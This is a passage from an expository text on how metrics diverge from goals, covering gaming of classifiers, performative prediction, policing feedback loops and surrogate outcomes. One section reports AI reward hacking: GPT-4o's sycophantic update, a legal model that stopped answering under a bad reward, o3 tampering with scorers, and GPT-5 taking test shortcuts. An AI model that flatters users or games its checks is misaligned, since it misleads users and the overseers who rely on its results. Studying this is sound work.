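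One example starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants pupils whose homes had more than 100 books before anyone knew the rule, and a place is worth as much to a family as 60 books cost. If the school sets the threshold at 100, every family that started with more than 40 books will own or buy enough to qualify. If it sets the threshold at 160, only families that started with more than 100 will.

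The higher threshold restores the school's accuracy, but a family with 110 books now has to buy 50 that nobody will read. The threshold also works only if all families would pay the same amount for a place. A rich family that would pay for 120 extra books can get in with 41, while a poor one that can afford only 20 needs more than 140. The school would have to know how easily each family can afford extra books, and its rule would favour those that can afford them most easily.

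Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can find a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost. The cost of buying books is one of them, because it depends only on how many books a family has and how many it needs. For costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier when spammers adapted even a little, and when the assumed costs were partly wrong.

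In this game, changing the facts never changes what Jury wants to know. That holds for the attic full of books, but a jobseeker who learns a language to raise her score also gains a skill. A rule designed to resist every change would give her no credit for it. Telling manipulation from improvement requires knowing what causes the goal, so the difficulties with causes described in the last section apply here too.

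### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also change the data without trying to influence the score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts.

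In their notation, θ stands for the model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. An organisation that retrains its model on its latest data chooses

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ on D(θ now)

A model is *stable* if this procedure returns the same model, which means that it is the best fit to the data it has produced. A different model can be the most accurate overall, meaning that it has the lowest average loss on its own data, D(θ).

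One of the paper's examples has a single number to learn, and it adapts easily to the employment service. Half of all jobseekers have worked recently (x = 1) and half haven't (x = −1). The model predicts that a share ½ + θx of each group will find work. Caseworkers give more attention to people with high scores, so the share that really finds work is

½ + μx + εθx

where μ is the difference that recent work makes by itself and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Without any influence from a model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second find work.

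| Model | θ | Predicted shares | Actual shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.100 | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% |
| Retrained once | 0.130 | 63% and 37% | 63.9% and 36.1% |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% |
| Most accurate | 0.250 | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% |

Each time the service retrains the model, θ moves towards μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.143. At that value the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so an auditor who compared them would find nothing wrong. But 4.3% of the people without recent work are jobless because of the model's influence, and the data can't show this because there is no record of what would have happened without the model.

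The model in the last row has the lowest squared error, at 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable model, even though its predictions are further from the actual shares. It pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each person's outcome less random and so easier to predict. The total number of people in work is the same in every row, so a model's stability and accuracy don't show whether it helps people. A service that searched for the most accurate model would end up with the greatest inequality in the table.

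Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Under slightly different conditions, the stable model is also close to the most accurate one. When the conditions fail, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst available model, as measured by each model's loss on the data it gives rise to.

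Newer work gives some reason for optimism about strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. If q is a video's quality, f the current prediction and β the strength of the feedback, average watch time is q + βf. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions during training, so the next prediction is

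f(next) = (q + βf) / (1 + δ)

With β = 3 and no penalty, any error triples each time the platform retrains. With a penalty of δ = 6, predictions settle at q/(1 + δ − β), which is a quarter of the video's quality. These predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly even though the feedback is three times as strong as the effect of quality.

That result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt also derives a formula for feedback that varies between videos. Suppose a video of quality 1 has β = 5, because people can't stop watching once they see it, and one of quality 2 has β = 0. With the same penalty, the predictions for them settle at 0.50 and 0.29, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's "stable signal" is also only the part of the recorded outcome that doesn't depend on the model, so if watch time leaves out something people value, retraining can't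 recover it.

### Records that confirm themselves

Predictive policing can make this kind of error permanent. Software forecasts where crime will happen, commanders send patrols there, and the crimes the patrols find go into the data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose the urn starts with six balls for the north of a city and four for the south, because the police happened to record more crime in the north last year. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to that area and puts the ball back, adding another ball for that area if the patrol finds a crime. In either area, the patrol has a 20% chance of finding a crime on each day it visits.

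On average, 60% of the new balls will be for the north, since 60% of the patrols go there. The expected share for the north therefore stays at 60% however long the process runs. Early luck moves the actual share up or down before it gradually settles. The north has about a 75% chance of permanently getting more than half of the patrols, although the two areas have the same amount of crime.

A small real difference in crime grows into a very large difference in patrols. If patrols find crime on 20% of visits to the north and 18% of visits to the south, the north's share of visits tends towards 100%. A commander who looked at the records would see almost all the city's recorded crime in the north and conclude that the software had been right.

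The software makes this mistake because it counts the crimes that patrols find, not the crimes they find per visit. Ensign and colleagues suggested drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. When the north has 60% of the balls, it gains one on 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4.8% of days, and the south gains one on 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.8%, so the shares move towards half each. The correction discards about half of the finds, and police can apply it only if they know where they sent their patrols.

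Real records also include crimes that the public reports, which depend less on patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it. Perdomo and colleagues mention that patrols may also have the opposite effect by deterring crime, which would lower the count in the area they visit most. The urn model shows that police records can confirm a false forecast indefinitely. Those records aren't enough to establish how far this has happened in any particular city.

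### Models that learn to please the scorer

Training favours high-scoring outputs whatever the reason for the score, so a language model can behave as the college did without knowing about its metric or wanting anything. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or impulsive. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new signal had weakened the influence of the main reward signal,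 which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, so its account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

The update scored well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But a comparison based on what users like has the same flaw as the thumbs-up button. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

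### The lawyer who never answers

*Better Call Reward*, the experiment in which a model's legal accuracy fell almost from the start of training, shows in more detail how a bad score shapes an answer. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the number of citations (weighted 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3). The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. The test had 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 kinds of legal task, and the model was told to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

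| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, where it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and on nine of them it fell to zero. Among the answers the model did give, 65.7% were correct, but this figure is based on only about 35 answers and the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, so it doesn't establish that the model still knew as much law as before. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy among the answers it gave fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, which was one correct answer out of five.

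The paper calls this strategic abstention, and proves that never answering is the best policy under such a reward if giving an answer adds nothing to the reward and the model can write equally impressive text without one. Judging by the training logs, though, the answer may simply have been cut off, because it had to come last and the researchers had limited each output to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward kept rising up to a length of about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows, and outputs grew from an average of 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

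Training raised the score but made the model nearly useless for the task. The experiment shows how this failure happens but not how common it is, because it used one model and one training run, and no company would sell a legal model trained without any reward for being right.

The researchers' own warning signal, a "Confidence Theater Score" meant to detect text that looks more expert than it is, also failed. The score depended almost entirely on length, which training also rewarded, and by the end nearly every output had the maximum score. A citation check failed too, because it tested only whether case names had a plausible form. All 12 names it found in one set of outputs passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long". The researchers suspect that the model had memorised a pattern, and say that only a search of a legal database could show which cases are real.

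### How often leading models do it

Leading models game their scoring much more often on some tasks than on others. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the scoring or exploited a flaw in it in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI-research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and altered the timer. METR thought the rates might differ because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

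*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) detects shortcuts without anyone having to judge each case. The automatic tests in its programming tasks contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut that violates the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Because these tasks left no honest way to pass, that figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work.

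Both measurements concern models from 2025, which newer ones have replaced, and neither gives a rate that would apply to another task. They do show that neither greater ability nor knowledge of what the user wants is enough to prevent reward hacking, since these models were highly capable and o3 could describe its behaviour as unwanted when asked.

### Hiding or changing the metric

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping a metric secret will stop agents from exploiting it for long. Details leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule by observing whom it accepts. In public services, the law may also require openness, and a jobseeker who can't see why she scored 0.12 can't correct a mistake or find out what would help her.

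Secrecy is more practical with AI models, because a developer can keep the tests where the model can't reach them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, shortcuts almost disappeared. But programmers normally use tests to find their mistakes, and the models then did worse on ordinary tasks that had an honest solution. Letting models read the tests but not change them was a compromise.

An organisation can instead change its metric from time to time. The American training programme did so repeatedly, but agencies kept finding new responses. Heckman and colleagues' book explains that the people who run a programme every day learn which actions improve the measured results, while the officials who design the metric are too far from the daily work to foresee them all. Changing a metric can also remove a useful incentive by accident. The government dropped a target for low costs because it seemed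 to discourage long courses. Agencies then offered more classroom training in vocational skills, which raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training did.

The programme that replaced it in 2000 measured employment six months after people started work, which made the reporting date harder to exploit. But it no longer adjusted targets automatically for the kind of people an agency served. Barnow and Smith cite a government survey of several states that found agencies were registering only half as many people as before. Part of the drop came from the change of system, but some agencies were also reluctant to register anyone who might lower their results. Frequent changes also make it hard to compare one year with another, so the government may not know whether the programme is improving.

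### Audits and extra measures

Auditors can look for traces of manipulation. Heckman and colleagues' book describes how two economists, Jacob and Levitt, detected cheating by teachers. They looked for classes with both an unexpected jump in test scores and suspicious patterns of answers, since either sign alone could be innocent. Courty and Marschke later proposed a more general test, comparing how closely a metric followed the goal before and after money depended on it. If the correlation falls, people are probably exploiting the metric. They found some evidence of this when the training programme introduced its three-month measures. But the test requires data on the goal itself, and audits use money and staff time that could go into training.

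Auditors can subtract a distortion when they know its size. If every agency's timing added 11 points to its employment rate, the government could deduct 11 points from each rate and rank the agencies as before. But if some agencies added 20 points and others none, a flat deduction would penalize the honest ones.

Using several metrics at once makes it harder to raise the total by neglecting something. One study in Heckman and colleagues' book found that when American car dealers set their managers' pay, they combine measures that offset each other's weaknesses, give less weight to measures that encourage short-term thinking, and add bonuses based on a supervisor's judgement. Supervisors can notice things that no formula includes, but they can also have favourites. More measures are also harder to manage. When the training programme went from four measures to eight, the people running it complained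 that there were too many, and its successor had 17. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that even with 17 measures, anything they all leave out is still unprotected.

Barnow and Smith prefer to measure the gain directly. The programme would randomly assign a modest share of applicants to its most basic services, then compare their later earnings with everyone else's. An agency wouldn't benefit from enrolling people who were going to find work anyway, since both groups would include them. However, some people would get less help than they might have had. Most local agencies are also too small for a reliable comparison, so the method might work only for whole states or for averages over several years.

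### Checks outside the training

For a trained model, the closest equivalent is a check that was not part of its reward. In the legal experiment, the researchers recorded accuracy throughout without rewarding it, and the problem was visible in the figures within 45 steps. The check has to measure something different from what the reward measures. The Confidence Theater Score was not part of the reward either, but it rose for the same reason.

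In the legal experiment, rewarding the model for passing the check that found the fault would probably help, but the size of the bonus matters. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and the trained model's typical output scored about 1.0, so a small bonus for correct answers would still leave a long text without an answer ahead of a short correct one. The researchers estimate that the bonus would have to exceed about 2. As easier fixes, they also suggest asking for the answer first and no longer rewarding length beyond the limit.

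If accuracy were added to the reward, however, it would no longer work as an independent check, and the researchers would need a different one to find the next fault. A check also loses its value, though more slowly, if developers never train on it but use it to decide which version of a model to release. After 100 versions, the best result will be partly due to luck or to some feature that the check rewards by mistake. Developers can keep a check useful for longer by using it rarely, but then they will find problems later, perhaps after the model is released.

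## Short-run records and long-run goals

Even if the employment service has accurate records, knows what causes what, and deals with people who don't manipulate its scores, it still has to choose a programme for the 24-year-old shop assistant before it can see the long-run result. It wants her to have a good working life over decades, but its model can learn only from what has already happened to other people.

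### Why early outcomes dominate the records

Suppose 20,000 jobseekers register each year and the service has kept records for ten years. The number of people it can learn from depends on how long it has to wait for the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | People whose outcome the service knows |
|---|---|
| In work after six months | 190,000 |
| In work after five years | 100,000 |
| In work after nine years | 20,000 |
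| Earnings at forty, for people who registered at 24 | 0 |

The 20,000 people in the third row attended programmes nine or ten years ago, some of which may no longer exist. Late outcomes also depend more on things other than the programme, such as illness, children and recessions, so detecting the same effect requires more people. Researchers also lose touch with people over time. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used a large trial of the American job-training programme whose agencies manipulated their reporting dates. The trial's surveys had a response rate of 83% after 18 months and 77% after 30 months.

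Judging by early outcomes also lets an organisation try more things. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a day to discuss how companies judge changes to their products. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 randomised experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. A team that decides after two weeks can test 26 versions of a product one after another in a year, while a team that waits a year can test one. Even if the first team cares just as much about the long run, it chooses between versions almost entirely on two-week results.

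A *surrogate* is an early outcome that predicts or stands in for a later one. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and schools use test scores for later earnings. The simplest kind is an early value of the same metric, such as employment at month six in place of employment at year nine.

### Combining several early outcomes

A single surrogate can miss most of what a programme does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one forecast of the late outcome. Their method needs data from a trial of the new programme, with only early outcomes, and older records with both early and late outcomes. The older records don't have to show who attended which programme.

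1. Use the older records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from facts about people before the programme. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new trial.
3. Subtract the average index of the people who did not get the programme from the average index of those who did.

Suppose the service wants to raise the share of the next ten years that people spend in work. In its older records, the best prediction of that share is

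0.30 + 0.25·W + 0.40·E

where W is 1 for people who had a job at month six and E is 1 for people who had passed the first exam in a skilled trade by then. The service then runs a trial that compares two programmes with no programme at all.

| Programme | Effect on W | Effect on E | Estimated effect on the ten-year share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | +0.60 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.60 = +0.15 |
| Electricians' course | −0.10 | +0.60 | −0.025 + 0.24 = +0.215 |

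The warehouse job does far better on employment at month six, but the course ranks higher on the index. To find this out, the service only had to record a second early outcome that reflects the course's purpose, rather than wait ten years.

For the estimate to be correct, three assumptions have to hold:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the people who got the programme in the trial were otherwise similar to those who didn't. Random assignment takes care of this.
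- *Surrogacy*: once we know people's early outcomes, knowing whether they attended the programme tells us nothing more about their late outcomes. This fails if the course also gives people confidence that neither W nor E captures.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early outcomes and the same background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the older records and in the trial.

Surrogacy requires that how someone reached an early outcome makes no difference to the later one. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie shows how this can fail with an example based on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose that of 100 women, 30 will always work, 40 will work only while an employer receives a subsidy, and 30 will never work. In records from before the subsidy, the women who work at age 23 are the same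 ones who work at age 30, so early employment predicts later employment perfectly. A subsidy then raises the number working at age 23 from 30 to 70. The index predicts that 70 will be working at age 30, but only 30 will be, because the subsidy will have ended.

McKenzie would trust an index more if it covered several dates, including some after the subsidy ended, and a wider range of outcomes, such as wages, hours and attitudes to work. The later dates would expose the problem in this example, because the 40 women would stop working as soon as the subsidy stopped.

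The assumption that past and current registrants are comparable gets harder to defend as the horizon gets longer. To learn how outcomes at 24 predict earnings at 40, the service needs records of people who registered at least 16 years ago. It then has to assume that an electrician's exam is worth as much now as it was then.

### A nine-year test in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a trial of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers had followed both groups for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

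Athey and colleagues tested whether someone could have forecast this figure much earlier. They set aside Riverside's later outcomes and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. For comparison, they calculated a "naive" estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
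|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimate was almost exactly right, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect. The index estimate was also more precise than one made by waiting for the real outcome. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, and the rounded figures in its table suggest a slightly larger one. This is possible because the index leaves out later changes in people's lives that their early outcomes don't predict.

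Predicting the nine-year average from six quarters was easier than it sounds, because the average includes those six quarters. The naive estimates are running averages, so one can calculate the effect in each 18-month period from them. It was about 12 points in the first period, then 10, 7, 5.5, 2.5 and 2. The first period, which the index already contained, contributes about 2 of the 6.4 points in the nine-year average. The index still forecast very well how the effect would fade. For the other seven and a half years, it implied an average effect of 5.0 points, and the actual average was 5.3.

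Employment at the end of the nine years was harder to predict. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) used the same data to predict employment in the final year. Extrapolating the average effect from the first 32 quarters gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the true effect. A surrogate index came closer, and it improved when they added earnings and welfare payments and extended the data from 16 quarters to 32, though 32 quarters covers eight of the nine years.

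Because Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed the check, because the programme made no detectable further difference among people with the same early outcomes. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. That difference had little effect on the estimate here, but an analyst without the late outcomes could not have known this. Without surrogacy, but with the other assumptions, the data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If comparability is dropped instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

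Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more emphasis on training, and Riverside became famous for its early results. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2001) reanalysed the trials and concluded that work-first programmes did better than training in the early years but that this advantage "disappears in later years". This shows that training caught up, but not that it overtook work-first programmes, which is the more common claim.

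Their later article, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2006), makes a stronger case for training. The ban that kept control groups out of the programme eventually expired, so some of the apparent fading might come from those groups getting the same help, a possibility the article's appendix examines. Either way, a tool that chose between the two approaches using 18 months of employment data would have favoured work-first programmes because of a temporary lead.

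### Estimates that come out too low

One success in California doesn't show how well the method works elsewhere. Other researchers tested it on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, comparing its forecasts with the actual results. On average, it underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations, whichever prediction method they used. For a programme with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that would be a quarter of the benefit. The forecasts were more precise than the long-run estimates from the trials, with standard errors about half the size. The researchers suspect that missing surrogates and errors in the prediction model caused the underestimates.

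Lal and colleagues show how noise in the early outcomes can produce errors in this direction. Suppose a programme works by changing some state that nobody observes, such as a person's skill, and the service has k measures of it, each with its own independent error. If the regression uses all k measures, the share of the true effect that it recovers is

k·Var(S) / (k·Var(S) + Var(E))

where S is the hidden state and E is the error in one measure. If the two vary equally, one measure recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Measures that share the same error help less.

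Lal and colleagues also show that the loss is greater for states that the data measure poorly. This can put programmes in the wrong order, whereas an estimate that was too low by the same fraction for every programme would still rank them correctly. Suppose the electricians' course is worth 10 points and works through skill, which the service measures once. The warehouse job is worth 7 points and works through attachment to an employer, which payroll data measure nine times. The index gives the course 5 points and the warehouse job 6.3. If payroll data remain cheaper than tests of skill, this error will repeatedly favour placements over training.

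### Job-training targets and long-run gains

The American job-training programme used much cruder surrogates than an index. It rewarded agencies for trainees' wages and employment when the trainees left, and for their earnings and employment 13 weeks later. Heckman and colleagues tested whether these measures predicted how much the programme had raised people's earnings and employment 18 or 30 months after they applied. They used a trial in which 16 of the local centres barred a randomly chosen control group from the programme for 18 months.

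Since no record shows the same person both with and without training, the researchers divided people into 43 overlapping groups by age, education, time since their last job and similar facts. For each group, they compared the average performance measure with the average gain, the difference between its treatment and control members. If the targets were good surrogates, groups that did better on them should have gained more.

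The targets did not predict the gains, and in some cases groups with better results gained less. Heckman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002, describing the measures as "weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long run impacts".

Their second method compared trainees with people at the same percentile of earnings in the control group, which assumes that training doesn't change people's order in the earnings distribution. Among adult women, the bottom fifth had no earnings with or without the programme. From there up to the 90th percentile, the gain was close to $800 over 18 months. A woman near the top of this range would have looked far better on an agency's record than one near the bottom, though both gained about the same amount from the programme. The 16 centres had volunteered for the trial, and the researchers call their results suggestive for the programme as a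 whole.

The targets failed only partly because they were short-term. They also ignored how much of a trainee's success was due to the training, and a target based on employment after ten years would have the same fault. In California, however, Athey and colleagues used the index to compare two randomly assigned groups. The job-training targets involved no such comparison, and the ordinary administrative records used to train an AI system usually don't either.

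### The surrogate paradox

An early outcome can also be misleading about the direction of an effect. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that normally accompanies a good outcome, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly two decades of work on when this can happen. One basic result, which VanderWeele proved in 2013, is that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction.

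Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple example:

surrogate = A + αX + noise
outcome = −A + αX + noise

A is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. X is 1 for a random half of people, who might have stronger prospects, and α is the size of their advantage. The noise terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between surrogate and outcome is (α² − 1) / (α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α = 10. But the treatment raises each person's surrogate by one point and lowers their outcome by one. Almost all the correlation comes from X, which the treatment doesn't change.

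The best-known real case involves heart-rhythm drugs. Heart-attack survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

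The investigators enrolled only patients whose surrogate, the number of extra heartbeats, had improved on the drugs, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms. The surrogacy assumption failed because the drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure.

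Adding more surrogates can help if they capture effects on the long-run outcome that the existing ones miss. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company finds that people who click on its informative advertisements often go on to buy. If it then uses clicks to judge a clickbait advertisement, it will overestimate sales. Also measuring the time people spend on its website would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

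Getting the direction right may still not be enough when places are limited. In another example from Xu and colleagues, a treatment helps everyone on both the surrogate and the outcome, but the people who gain most on one gain least on the other. With numbers chosen for the employment service, it looks like this:

| Group (half of all jobseekers each) | Gain in the early outcome | Gain in the late outcome |
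|---|---|---|
| Weak prospects | 3 | 3 |
| Strong prospects | 5 | 1 |

If the service can help half of all jobseekers and chooses them by early gain, it picks those with strong prospects, and their late gain averages 1. Choosing at random would average 2, and choosing the people with the largest late gains would average 3. A tool that ranks people for scarce help therefore needs a surrogate that ranks them in the same order as their late gains would, and a trial of the average effect can't show whether it does.

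Liu and colleagues propose a cautious way to use surrogates. Their method considers many possible relationships between a person's early and late gains, all compatible with the trial data, and chooses the transformation of the surrogate that does best in the worst of them. When the data don't rule out a misleading surrogate, the method gives it little or no weight. This makes the forecast less accurate if the surrogate was in fact sound.

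### How often do early results mislead platforms?

People tend to write about striking failures, which may make such failures seem more common than they are. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted do not consider reversals of direction a common problem. They think published work exaggerates them because reversals are more interesting to read about.

The strongest figure comes from Netflix, where researchers looked back at 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as the decision after two months. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, a feature that added notification badges increased daily users by 7% at first and still increased them by 2.5% in the long run. The experts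 also found that a metric's early value is often hard to beat as a forecast of its later value, even with elaborate models.

This is good evidence that a company can usually trust the direction of an early result, at least over a couple of months. The significance of the 95% agreement depends on how often Netflix launches the changes it tests. If only 10 of the 200 changes had deserved a launch, a rule of never launching anything would also have agreed 95% of the time. Two months is also short compared with the decades that matter to the employment service. Companies stop experiments that look bad early on, so they have little evidence about changes that start badly and then improve, as the electricians' course would.

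Many of the known reversals involve the quality of what people see. The table shows three that Sigerson and colleagues describe.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users | After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, the group was less active overall |
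| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |

The experts say that some pricing experiments are also prone to reversals, as are games that extract so much money from players that the players leave. A system that searches for whatever raises this week's clicks will eventually find clickbait, so it may produce reversals more often than the average experiment does. A platform could accept being wrong one time in twenty if reversals were scattered at random, but it can't assume that rate will hold for such a system.

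A short-run effect can also mislead if it later grows without changing direction. In an experiment at the internet radio company Pandora that lasted almost two years, the effects of playing more or fewer advertisements could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. If extra advertisements raised revenue per hour of listening by 3%, but reduced listening by 2% after two months and by 4.5% after a year, total revenue would be up by about 1% at two months and down by about 1.6% at a year. A company that stopped the test after two months would wrongly decide to keep the extra advertisements.

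The Pandora team also tried to estimate the long-run effects from ordinary records, without an experiment, using several standard statistical methods for removing the influence of other factors. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. This matters for AI trained on logs, which are the same kind of data. However, Sigerson and colleagues report that two organisations built surrogates from ordinary records and found that these led to much the same decisions as the real long-run outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that such checks often include too few long experiments to detect a serious fault.

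Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found a more specific problem in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. A surrogate index estimates how outcomes develop over time, such as how this month's orders predict next month's, and assumes that the effects of a change develop in the same way. At DoorDash they didn't, and a test rejected the hypothesis that outcomes and effects followed the same linear trend (p ≈ 0.00002).

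### Long-run use is still a metric

Even a perfect forecast of a late metric may leave a large discrepancy, because ξ now has two parts:

ξ = (early metric − late metric) + (late metric − goal)

For the shop assistant's two options, suppose the service also had a score for employment over ten years.

| Option | Month-six score | Ten-year score | True worth | Early minus late | Late minus goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
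| Warehouse job | 71 | 55 | 40 | +16 | +15 |
| Electricians' course | 12 | 80 | 75 | −68 | +5 |

Waiting ten years would rank the two programmes correctly here. But employment over ten years still overrates the warehouse job, because it leaves out wages and whether she likes the work.

The evidence from platforms is almost entirely about the first part. The platforms' experts saw the central problem as using a week of clicks, likes and other activity to predict the number of daily users six months later. Solving it would tell a company whether people will keep coming back, but not whether they will be glad they did. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube suggest that long-run use is closer than short-run use to what people want, since people eventually used a service more when it showed them less rubbish, but the gap between long-run use and what people want may still be large.

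In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users to rate posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and posts that they would have seen in a newest-first feed. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked posts. But they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, and it showed them more posts that expressed anger or hostility towards the other political side. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, though users might also see fewer posts from the other side.

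People in the audit liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, so it is hard to claim that engagement is a worthless metric. The audit also shows that a small average benefit can hide the fact that the metric and the goal diverge for a particular kind of content. It covered one platform at one time and measured only immediate opinions. Someone might enjoy an angry post but later regret how they spent the evening, or dislike a post that later proves useful.

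### Running longer experiments

The most reliable way to learn about late outcomes is to wait for some of them. In a *long-run holdout*, a company gives a change to most users but withholds it from a small random group for many months. Facebook's two-year experiment with quality signals was one, except that the holdout group went without protections that everyone else had. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few such long tests, because a company can't otherwise check whether its surrogates work.

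Holdouts are expensive to maintain, and if the change turns out to be good, they withhold it from some people. Companies also keep revising a product while the experiment runs, so a two-year result may describe a series of changes rather than the original one. The employment service has an advantage over a platform. When its staff don't know which of two programmes is better, it can randomly assign some people to one or the other, then follow them for decades in payroll or tax records at little extra cost. The results would come too late for the shop assistant, but they would show whether the service's index had been accurate for people like her.

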